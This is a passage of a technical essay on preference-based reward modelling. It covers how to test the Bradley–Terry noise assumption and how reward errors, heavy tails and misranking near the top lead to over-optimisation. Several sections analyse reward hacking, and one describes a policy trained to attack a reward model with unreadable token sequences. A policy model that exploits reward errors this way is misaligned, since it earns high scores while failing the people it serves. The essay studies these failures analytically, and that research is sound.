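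The reply is reasonable up to a point, and it shows that there need not be a single true reward behind the labels. But the choice of summary is a value judgement, which anyone who fits a reward by maximum likelihood makes implicitly. The Borda count gives everyone's preferences the same limited weight, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the pooled reward steers the chatbot away from the subject, even though it matters greatly to the rest. They also point out that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

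It is harder to defend giving more weight to people who label more pairs, or letting the ranking depend on which responses happen to be in the pool. A developer who wanted a Borda count would presumably choose the annotators and responses deliberately.

Maximising average reward instead would not avoid the problem, because each person's Bradley–Terry reward is measured in units of that person's own noise. In the earlier mixture, the 40% might favour B by 4 because they care more or because they judge more consistently. In the second case, averaging the two groups' rewards gives the 40% extra influence just for being consistent. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so comparing the strength of preferences between people requires a further assumption.

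## Testing the noise model on real preference data

If the assumed noise model is wrong, the labels should differ systematically from what the fitted model predicts. Econometricians have two general tests for this, and comparison data allow several simpler checks. Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to run the most informative of these.

### White's information matrix test

White's 1982 paper uses the two matrices in the sandwich formula to test whether a model is correct. When the model is correct, the curvature matrix $A$ equals the score variance $B$, so a clear difference between their estimates means the model is wrong.

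For preference labels and a reward that is linear in the embedding, let $z$ be the embedding difference, $\hat p$ the fitted probability that the first response wins, and $y$ the label, which is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. One comparison adds $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,zz^\top$ to the estimate of $A$ and $(y-\hat p)^2 zz^\top$ to the estimate of $B$. Because $y^2 = y$, the second minus the first is

$$(y-\hat p)(1-2\hat p)\,zz^\top.$$

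The analyst averages this over the data and divides the average by its standard error, which is adjusted because $\hat p$ was estimated from the same data. With several features, a chi-squared statistic combines the distinct entries of the matrix. Since $y - \hat p$ is the prediction error, the test checks whether the errors vary with the model's confidence and the size of the embedding difference.

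Suppose the responses differ in one feature, by 1 unit in half the pairs and by 3 units in the other half. The true reward is 1 per unit, and 10% of the labels are flipped. The Bradley–Terry estimate then converges to 0.64 per unit. The fitted model predicts that the higher-reward response is chosen in 65.5% of the pairs with the small difference and 87.2% of those with the large one. The recorded rates are 68.5% and 86.2%. These prediction errors make $B$ about 5% larger than $A$. A test at the 5% level needs about 3,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

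The test becomes impractical with many features. Liu and colleagues fitted their reward to 2,048 features, which gives about 2.1 million distinct matrix entries for only 42,306 comparisons. An analyst could test a few chosen combinations of features, but would miss errors elsewhere. In a fully trained network, $A$ is also singular, and early stopping leaves the average score nonzero. Shalizi notes that most tests in White's 1994 book are for one specific violation, while this one is more general. Because it is general, an analyst cannot tell from a rejection whether the link, the flip rate or the reward function is wrong.

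### Hausman's comparison of two estimators

Jerry Hausman proposed a different test in 1978. It needs two estimators that converge to the same value if the model is correct and usually to different values if it is not. One, $\hat b$, must be efficient under the model, as maximum likelihood is, but the other, $\tilde b$, can be less precise.

An efficient estimator is uncorrelated with the difference $\tilde b - \hat b$ in large samples. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the difference to $\hat b$ would make it more precise. Therefore

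$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde b - \hat b) = \mathrm{Var}(\tilde b) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat b),$$

and the squared difference divided by this variance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the model is correct. In the example above, $\hat b$ could use all the pairs and $\tilde b$ only those that differ by 1 unit. They converge to 0.64 and 0.78. Detecting this takes about as many comparisons as White's test, because with one coefficient and two sizes of difference the data can depart from the model in only one way.

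Comparing weights doesn't work for neural networks, because different weights can give identical scores. An analyst can compare reward gaps on held-out pairs instead, but two training runs also differ in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the stopping point, and the variance formula doesn't account for these differences. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, found that model size and the choice of starting model affected performance most. A developer would have to retrain both networks many times on labels simulated from the fitted model to learn how large a difference to expect under a correct noise model. That is practical for a linear layer on frozen embeddings, but much less so for a large network.

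### Checks specific to comparisons

#### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if responses it expects to win 80% of the time do win 80% of the time. To check this, an analyst sorts held-out pairs into groups by predicted probability, which under Bradley–Terry is the same as sorting by reward gap. The expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar y_k - \bar p_k\big|,$$

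where group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ pairs, $\bar y_k$ is the share won by the first response and $\bar p_k$ the average prediction. One label per pair is enough, because the check pools many pairs.

Pooling can also hide errors. If half the pairs in the 70% group have a true probability of 50% and the rest 90%, the group looks perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration, however, may come from overfitting rather than the link.

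With several labels per pair, we can compare predictions with votes on each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability that a response is preferred and the fraction of annotators who chose it. Even a perfect model scores above zero, because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true probability. With three independent votes on pairs whose true probability is 70%, a perfect model averages 0.07.

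#### Triples and cycles

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. If A beats B and B beats C, each 80% of the time, the log-odds of A over C are 2.77 under the logistic link and 3.03 under the probit link. Testing which link fits, with 80% power, takes about 4,200 votes on each of the three pairs. Analysts can pool triples, but not by averaging separate log-odds estimates, because a pair with only three votes, all unanimous, has an infinite estimate.

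A cycle is a more visible violation but easier to misread, because Bradley–Terry predicts some cycles. If each pair among responses A, B and C gets a single independent label, the labels form a cycle 25% of the time when the responses are equally good, and 12.7% of the time when each is one unit of reward better than the next. The model also predicts that the two directions, A over B over C over A and the reverse, are equally common, which is equivalent to the log-odds around the cycle adding up to zero. An excess of one direction would be evidence against the model, as would a majority cycle that persists as votes accumulate. An excess can be measured across prompts only if A, B and C mean the same thing each time, such as three particular language models.

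The survey by Fang and colleagues describes a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. Any increasing link implies this condition, so a violation would rule out both the logistic and probit links, but finding that the data satisfy it would not identify the right link.

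#### Independence of winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fits exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent. Checking independence requires many comparisons per prompt. But the responses can be dependent even when Bradley–Terry holds, so finding dependence does not count against the model. Suppose half the candidate responses are good and half are bad, the developer draws two at random, and annotators follow Bradley–Terry, choosing a good response over a bad one 80% of the time. Good responses then make up 65% of winners and 35% of losers. If winners and losers were independent, 22.75% of comparisons would be between two good responses, but the actual share is 25%.

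| Check | Labels needed | Other causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | One per pair, on many held-out pairs | Overfitting |
| Log-odds around triples | Many on each of the three pairs | Different tastes, flips |
| Majority cycles | Many on each of the three pairs | Different tastes |
| Independence | Many comparisons for one prompt | Drawing both responses from one pool |

### What one label per pair leaves open

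Most of these checks are impossible if each prompt has one pair and each pair has one label. Suppose the network is flexible enough to learn the exact recorded probability for every pair, and there are enough similar prompts for it to do so. The data still supply only one number per pair. If that number is 80%, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Logistic link, no flips | 1.39 |
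| Logistic link, 10% flips | 1.95 |
| Logistic link, noise scale 2 | 2.77 |
| Probit link $\Phi(\Delta)$, no flips | 0.84 |

Any link $F$ that can produce a recorded probability $p$ fits it exactly when the gap is set to $F^{-1}(p)$. The recorded probabilities place only an upper limit on the flip rate. If the strongest recorded preference is 97%, at most 3% of labels can be random flips.

Unlimited votes on a triple narrow the possible noise models but can still support the wrong one. In the probit example, two preferences are 80% and the third is 95.4%. If 2.7% of the labels are flipped, the recorded rates become 78.4%, 78.4% and 92.9%, and the first two log-odds add up almost exactly to the third. A Bradley–Terry model without flips therefore fits these rates almost perfectly, although both its link and its flip rate are wrong. More pairs with different gaps would reveal the error.

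The noise scale poses the same problem when it differs between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a prompt's scale can be identified in their model if several comparisons have known margins in units of reward, and no set of offsets to individual responses could reproduce those margins. A single comparison never meets this condition, and most prompts in their data have only one distinct pair, so they estimate the scale from features of the prompt, using all prompts together. They also show that variation in response length alone can make the fitted scales differ, so a large scale does not necessarily mean that annotators were uncertain.

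*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models each response's valuation as Gaussian, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons leave the common scale of these means and standard deviations undetermined, but both can be calculated from absolute judgements, using the probabilities that a valuation exceeds two fixed thresholds. For example, if a valuation exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. This calculation assumes that valuations are Gaussian, so it cannot test that assumption. For real datasets, the researchers derived the threshold labels from existing reward models or from ratings by language models, so the labels do not show how much people's valuations vary.

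Another solution is to make the reward known. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people a reward function before asking for their preferences, then compared how well two preference models predicted the answers. One model assumes that people compare the total reward of two behaviours, and the other how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. Both use the same logistic form, so the comparison tests what people evaluate but not the shape of their noise. Comparing several link functions in the same design would test the noise directly.

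### A formal test on human votes

Makur and Singh (2025) come closest to a formal test on human data in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*. They used votes from LMSYS, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. They gave each language model one score rather than scoring individual responses.

They fitted the scores on a random half of the votes and used the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true win probabilities and the fitted ones. For each pair, this requires an unbiased estimate of $p^2$, where $p$ is the pair's win probability. If the pair has $w$ wins in $k$ votes in the second half, that estimate is $w(w-1)/\big(k(k-1)\big)$. It needs at least two votes, so the method can't be used on a dataset with one label per pair. They set the rejection threshold at the 95th percentile of the statistic in data simulated from the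 model.

Makur and Singh began with the five language models that appeared most often and added two at a time, up to 21. With few models, about 10% of the random splits exceeded the threshold, close to the 5% expected under a correct noise model, but this rose to about 60% with 21 models. The pattern was the same for the logistic and probit links. They suggest using groups of about nine models for an accurate fit.

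This is decent evidence that a single score per language model is too simple when there are many models, but weaker evidence about the noise in individual choices. The data combine votes from different people on different prompts, and pooled votes can violate Bradley–Terry even if every person follows it exactly. Makur and Singh also kept the order of the two answers, so a tendency to favour the first answer would count as a violation. The splits reuse the same votes, so the 60% does not come from independent experiments.

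*CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates predicted by reward models with those implied by the Elo ratings that the same site computes from its votes, and found that the reward models overvalued some language models. Elo ratings themselves assume a logistic curve, so the comparison can reveal a biased reward but not a wrong link function.

### Reward-model calibration on human and other labels

For individual responses, the most useful human data come from Zhang and colleagues, who had four votes for each pair in MultiPref. They tested Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, which was not trained on MultiPref. When no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84%. When most annotators declared a tie, the average was still 76%. For the smaller model trained on every MultiPref vote, the two averages were 67%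 and 58%.

The 76% suggests overconfidence, but it is not a direct measure of calibration error. It always refers to the response the model scored higher, so random errors in either direction push it above 50%. The researchers also grouped pairs by their votes rather than by the model's prediction, and even a calibrated model cannot predict which pairs will end in ties.

Filtering makes other human datasets harder to use. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. Its successor, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), keeps only the three annotations of each pair that agree most. If five people gave only a binary verdict, at least three would always agree, so every retained set would be unanimous. A response that 70% of people prefer would then win 84% of the time. HelpSteer3's annotators use a graded scale, so some disagreement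 remains, but a model that predicted the probabilities of human choices perfectly would still look underconfident.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset with many human ratings of the same response pairs, which is what a calibration check needs. However, it compares reward models with people's absolute ratings using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. A wrong link function that preserved the order would therefore not change the result.

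Most published calibration errors are measured on benchmarks that name one correct response per pair. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 10% on RewardBench for models trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. It includes only settings with an error of at most 5% on validation data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* also uses RewardBench, and reports 26.7% for a baseline and 10.6% and 5.2% for two models that predict a distribution over ratings. *WildReward* (2026) reports less than 3% on another benchmark, RM-Bench, after fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to half the data. This fit corrects a wrong noise scale before the error is measured.

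These errors measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it matches the share of people who would choose a response. If 80% of people prefer the response that the benchmark calls correct, a reward model that predicts 80% predicts that share correctly but is underconfident on the benchmark. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most datasets have too few raters per pair to estimate such shares. It derives its own probabilities from repeated verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they describe the noise of an AI judge.

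### Intransitivity and rival preference models

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward can match every majority preference among a set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how common such cycles are in human judgements of language-model responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls human preferences "often intransitive", but its pipeline treats cycles as inconsistencies and corrects or down-weights the labels involved. A dataset cleaned this way will look more transitive than its annotators' preferences were. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a model with a transitive part for overall quality and a cyclic part for style, and presents the idea that human preferences split this way as a hypothesis. *Multiple latent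 orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines cycles observed in language models' choices rather than people's. It explains them as the result of mixing several consistent orderings, much as pooling the choices of people with different tastes can produce a cycle.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) drops the single score and predicts each preference from both responses. If such a model predicts human labels better, the reason could be that human preferences contain cycles, which a single score can't represent. But the more flexible model might also avoid errors that a single-score network makes on transitive preferences. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the gain is concentrated on triples of responses where people's majority choices form a cycle.

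Comparing links is harder still. Accuracy can't distinguish them, because every increasing, symmetric link predicts that the response with the higher reward wins. An analyst has to compare the likelihood of held-out labels, and the differences are tiny. If the true gaps were known and followed a standard normal distribution, distinguishing the link $\Phi(\Delta)$ from the best-fitting logistic curve would take on the order of 10,000 labels, and it would take more with estimated rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* reports better results than Bradley–Terry on four datasets with divided preferences, but its models also had the threshold labels, so the results don't show that Gaussian noise caused the gain. The paper also mentions that Frick's earlier Gaussian reward model (2025) performed about as well as Bradley–Terry.

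No decisive test of the logistic link on human judgements of individual responses appears to have been published. A dataset of 200 triples of responses, with 25 votes on each pair, could be enough. It would contain 15,000 votes, or 5,000 for each position in the triple. Separating the logistic and probit links takes about 4,200 when neighbouring preferences are near 80%, so 5,000 would suffice if pooling the triples loses little information. The same votes would give a first estimate of how often majority preferences form cycles.

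## From a wrong noise model to a wrong policy

Without a decisive test of the logistic link, developers train policies on reward models that may have been fitted with the wrong noise model. The harm depends on the kind of reward error and on which responses it affects. Multiplying every reward by the same constant may do no harm, but overrating one rare kind of response can make the policy produce little else.

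### Scale, shape and order errors

Fix one prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ under the KL penalty is the reference policy times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, so for any two responses

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without producing what the developer wanted. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often but the fitted reward scores the worse one higher, training makes it the more common of the two.

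Best-of-$n$ selection uses the reward without training the policy. It samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that this choice depends only on the ranks of the scores.

Suppose the reference policy writes response A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the results under four fitted rewards, for a policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ and for selection with $n = 8$.

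| Fitted reward | A, B, C | Trained policy's output | True reward, trained policy | True reward, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2, 1, 0 | 66%, 27%, 7% | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| Scale error | 4, 2, 0 | 95%, 5%, 0.2% | 1.94 | 1.55 |
| Shape error | 2, 1.8, 0 | 32%, 64%, 4% | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Order error | 1, 2, 0 | 4%, 92%, 3% | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The policy earns more true reward, but its KL divergence from the reference is 2.0 instead of 1.1. A developer who adjusts $\beta$ until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence gets the same policy with or without the doubling, but only if the rewards are scaled by the same factor on every prompt. If annotators judge proofs less consistently than greetings, the fitted reward gaps are too small on proofs, and a single $\beta$ moves the policy too little on proofs or too far on greetings.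 Best-of-$n$ is unaffected because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

A shape error, which a wrong link function or random flips can cause, stretches some reward gaps more than others but keeps the order. No value of $\beta$ turns the third row into the first, because the fitted gap between A and B is a ninth of the gap between B and C, while the true gaps are equal. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would still bring A up to 95%. In general, as $1/\beta$ increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and fitted reward under the current policy. This covariance is never negative if the fitted reward is an increasing function of the true one. A pure shape error can therefore make the policy use more KL divergence than it needs to reach a given average true reward, but it cannot make further optimisation lower that average.

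Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small reward model on HH-RLHF and raised the absolute value of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. With powers above 1, the stronger model's score first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while the training reward generally kept rising.

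The covariance argument implies that stretching alone cannot explain this collapse if training found the optimal policy. The small model presumably also misranked some responses, and the stretch gave the highest scores far more weight. The researchers kept $\beta$ at 1, so the stretch also changed the penalty's strength relative to the rewards.

### Errors among the best responses

Order errors do most damage near the top. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the fitted reward rearranges them without changing their overall distribution. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on $\beta$, so different errors can be compared at equal cost. If $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response with fitted reward $u$, the policy's average true reward is

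$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

Let $\beta = 0.1$, which gives a KL divergence of 1.30. With a correct reward, the policy's average true reward is 0.900. Reversing the order of the worst half of the responses lowers this to 0.898, but reversing the best half lowers it to 0.595. Both faulty rewards rank 75% of random pairs correctly, so accuracy on pairs does not distinguish them. The paper's own calculations show that ranking only the top 10% of responses correctly brings the policy close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence.

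Training on the fitted reward $\hat r$ instead of $r$ lowers the objective by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for $\hat r$. In the three-response example, this loss is 0.12 for the scale error, 0.15 for the shape error and 0.50 for the order error. For small errors, it is roughly $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r - r)/(2\beta)$, with the variance taken over responses from the trained policy.

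Developers usually measure errors on responses from some other distribution $\rho$, such as the reference policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove the bound

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(\hat r - r).$$

Here $C$ is the largest factor by which a response can become more common than it is under $\rho$ when a policy is trained on the fitted reward, the true reward, or any weighted average of the two. If $C$ is large, a small measured error does not guarantee a small loss.

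Their simplest example has one good response with true reward 0 and a set of bad ones with true reward $-1$. Suppose the reference policy writes a bad response once in 1,000 and the fitted reward for bad responses is $+1$. The mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.004, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad response. The trained policy writes bad responses 0.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

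### How a small error in the human model becomes a large one in the reward

The best-known results on this question concern demonstrations, not comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, and an algorithm infers the reward from the person's actions. The usual noise model makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

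#### Demonstrations

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a worst-case result for tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset, any assumed model of the person and any positive tolerance, there is a true model within that tolerance of the assumed one in KL divergence for which the squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half its maximum possible value. The observed actions are also the most likely ones under this true model.

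The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. Suppose the true model makes an observed action a billion times more likely when the reward parameter is below 0.001. Anyone who knew this would infer a very low parameter from the action. But if the interval around the action is narrow enough, the change barely affects the KL divergence, and nothing would lead the algorithm to infer an unusual value. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that behaviour would differ in this way at exactly the actions in the dataset.

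Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least some amount $c$ in every direction. The expected squared error is then at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

Neither theorem carries over directly to preference labels. The negative result relies on a huge change in probability within a narrow interval, and a label with two possible values has no such interval. The positive result fails as stated because a single comparison has no curvature in embedding directions where the two responses are the same. With one parameter and responses one unit apart, $c$ is the smallest value of $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. If gaps can reach 4, the factor $2/c$ is about 113, compared with about 8 if all gaps are near zero.

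Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in small grid worlds and in the Lunar Lander game, simulating people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They then collected demonstrations from 10 people and trained a network to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown parameter, and the assumed model moved directly towards the correct one, whereas a researcher improving a human model would not know which direction to move in.

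Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring reward errors by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 gives a distant reward that ranks policies the same way. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that ignores changes that don't affect the ranking. It ranges from 0, when two rewards rank policies the same way, to 1.

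By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a good inference from slightly wrong behaviour. Two rewards with almost opposite rankings can produce behaviour that differs by an arbitrarily small amount. The guarantee also fails if the algorithm is slightly wrong about the dynamics of the environment or the discount rate, which describes how much less people value later rewards. The distance can then reach 0.5, however small the mistake. But a wrong temperature does no harm, because it only rescales the reward.

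These are again worst cases. Comparing two complete responses involves no discount rate or dynamics, but the result about slightly wrong behaviour has a clear analogue. If the true reward gap between two responses is 0.01 and the fitted gap is $-0.01$, the probability of choosing the better response is 50.25% under the true gap and 49.75% under the fitted one, so the ranking is reversed. At $\beta = 0.5$ this changes the policy's odds by only 4%. The error is large in Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores the size of the reward, but it does little harm unless the developer magnifies the gaps by rescaling the rewards or lowering $\beta$. The result that a wrong temperature is harmless carries over only when one noise scale applies to everyone and every prompt.

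#### Comparisons

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study comparisons directly. They ask how an error in one preference probability spreads to another. If annotators compare A with C and B with C, the fitted gap between A and B is the difference between the other two gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, a small change in the probability $p_{AC}$ changes $p_{AB}$ by a multiple of

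$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}.$$

The denominator is close to zero when the preference for A over C is almost unanimous, so the multiple can be enormous. Suppose annotators prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. The multiple is then about 22. If one reward model fits the first preference as 99.99% and another as 98.01%, the predicted preference for A over B is 99.5% under one and 50% under the other. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the former, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

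The effect on a policy is even larger. The fitted gap between A and C is 9.21 in one reward model and 3.90 in the other, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the policies' odds of A against C differ by a factor of about 41,000. A large change in the reward gap can barely change the likelihood. A 99.99% preference implies about twice the reward gap of a 99% preference, but the KL divergence between them is below 0.01.

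Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the multiple is unbounded for every smooth, strictly increasing, symmetric link that approaches 0 and 1, so changing to another such link does not remove the problem. But large multiples occur only at extreme probabilities. Their formula for Bradley–Terry implies that the multiple exceeds 2 for 7.4% of all possible pairs of probabilities and 10 for 0.3%.

### Heavy tails in the reward error

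Non-Gaussian error also appears in the fitted reward, independently of annotators' choices. Let $V$ be a response's true utility and $U$ its fitted reward. The reward error $X = U - V$ varies from response to response, and its distribution under the reference policy may have light or heavy tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$. They prove that if $U$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and its KL cost is roughly

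$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(U>t)},$$

which tends to zero as $t$ grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, suppose the reward follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses has an average reward of about 15 and a KL divergence of 0.15. One that scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of its responses has the same average and a KL divergence of 0.0024. If the reward were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, policies with these divergences could raise the average by at most 0.95 and 0.12, respectively.

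If utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference must have almost the same average utility. The policy can therefore earn enormous rewards while being almost no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result does not require error and utility to be independent. It shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds. The result does not hold if the reward is bounded. Real language models have finitely many possible responses, so their rewards can only be approximately heavy-tailed.

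#### Where independence matters

For light-tailed errors the news is better, but only if error and utility are independent. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ in the optimal policy is then $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, and the two factors act separately. The average utility of the policy is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[V e^{V/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big]},$$

exactly as if there were no error. The policy spends some of its KL divergence on raising $X$ as well, but loses no utility at a given $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues conclude that utility grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, if utility is unbounded. The argument needs a finite average for $e^{X/\beta}$. Gaussian errors satisfy this at every $\beta$, but Laplace errors do so only while $\beta$ is larger than their scale.

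If error and utility are not independent, light tails don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep raising utility. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when utility lies between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of utility. To score above 10, a response from the middle group needs an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, while any other response needs a utility 10 standard deviations above average. Almost all of the highest scorers therefore come from the middle group. The paper gives the limit of their average utility as 0, but the limit is 1, because a response with slightly higher utility needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, stricter selection soon stops helping.

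Gui and colleagues derive the corresponding limits for best-of-$n$, which depend on the function $\psi(t) = -f'(t)/f(t)$. In the weighing example, this function measured how strongly an outlier pulls the estimate. If a response has an extreme score $s$ and the error is independent of the true reward, a true reward of $r$ requires an error of $s-r$. The error density at $s-r$ is roughly $e^{\psi(s)\,r}$ times the density at $s$. An extreme score therefore almost certainly belongs to an excellent response if $\psi$ grows without limit, but gives no information about the response if $\psi$ falls to zero, which is also why distant readings have almost no effect on the estimate under a Student-t likelihood.

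The next table shows what happens when half the responses are correct, with true reward 1, and half are incorrect, with true reward 0.

| Reward error | Limit of $\psi$ | Chance of a correct answer as $n \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\infty$ | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Student-t | 0 | 50% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 if correct, 2 if incorrect | not applicable | 0% |

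In the last row, incorrect responses win because their scores vary more, even though every error is Gaussian and averages zero. Gui and colleagues also simulated this kind of noise. In one simulation, the reward ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but increasing $n$ eventually lowered the true reward.

### Heavy-tailed label noise is a different problem

Heavy-tailed latent noise does not imply heavy-tailed reward error, or vice versa. Latent noise is the variation in one person's valuation of a response from one occasion to another, while reward error is the fitted reward's mistake on a response, which varies across responses.

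Suppose the latent noise follows the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so the link is $F(\Delta) = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan(\Delta/2)$. With unlimited labels on one pair, a Bradley–Terry fit turns a true gap of 10 into 2.70, a gap of 100 into 5.05 and a gap of 1,000 into 7.36. The extreme noise makes even strong preferences look uncertain, which compresses the fitted rewards instead of giving them heavy tails. If the true rewards are bounded and the comparisons connect all responses, the fitted rewards and their errors are also bounded.

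Conversely, the reward error can have heavy tails even when the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose the reward is linear in the embedding $\phi(x,y)$, and the estimated coefficients are off by a vector $d$ because the dataset is finite. The error on a response is then $d \cdot \phi(x,y)$, which has the tails of the embedding in the direction $d$, whatever noise produced the labels. A network can also give very high scores to text unlike anything the annotators read, and no noise model for the labels describes that mistake. A robust loss for preference labels would therefore not, in general, prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

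### Measured tails and over-optimisation

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

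This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but samples of this size can miss very rare responses, and the tests measured the reward rather than its error. Over-optimisation still occurs, as Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 when continuing to optimise a policy for a learned reward eventually lowered its true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between error and utility, as in their counterexample.

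Later work has mostly found the same light tails on ordinary text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for. But when a policy was trained to attack an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with token sequences that need not form readable text, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a Gaussian's under a KL penalty. A second reward model's score of the decoded text rose at first and then fell. The attack passed token IDs directly to the reward model and left out the prompt, so it shows a vulnerability rather than what ordinary training would produce.

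The researchers also replaced the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$,

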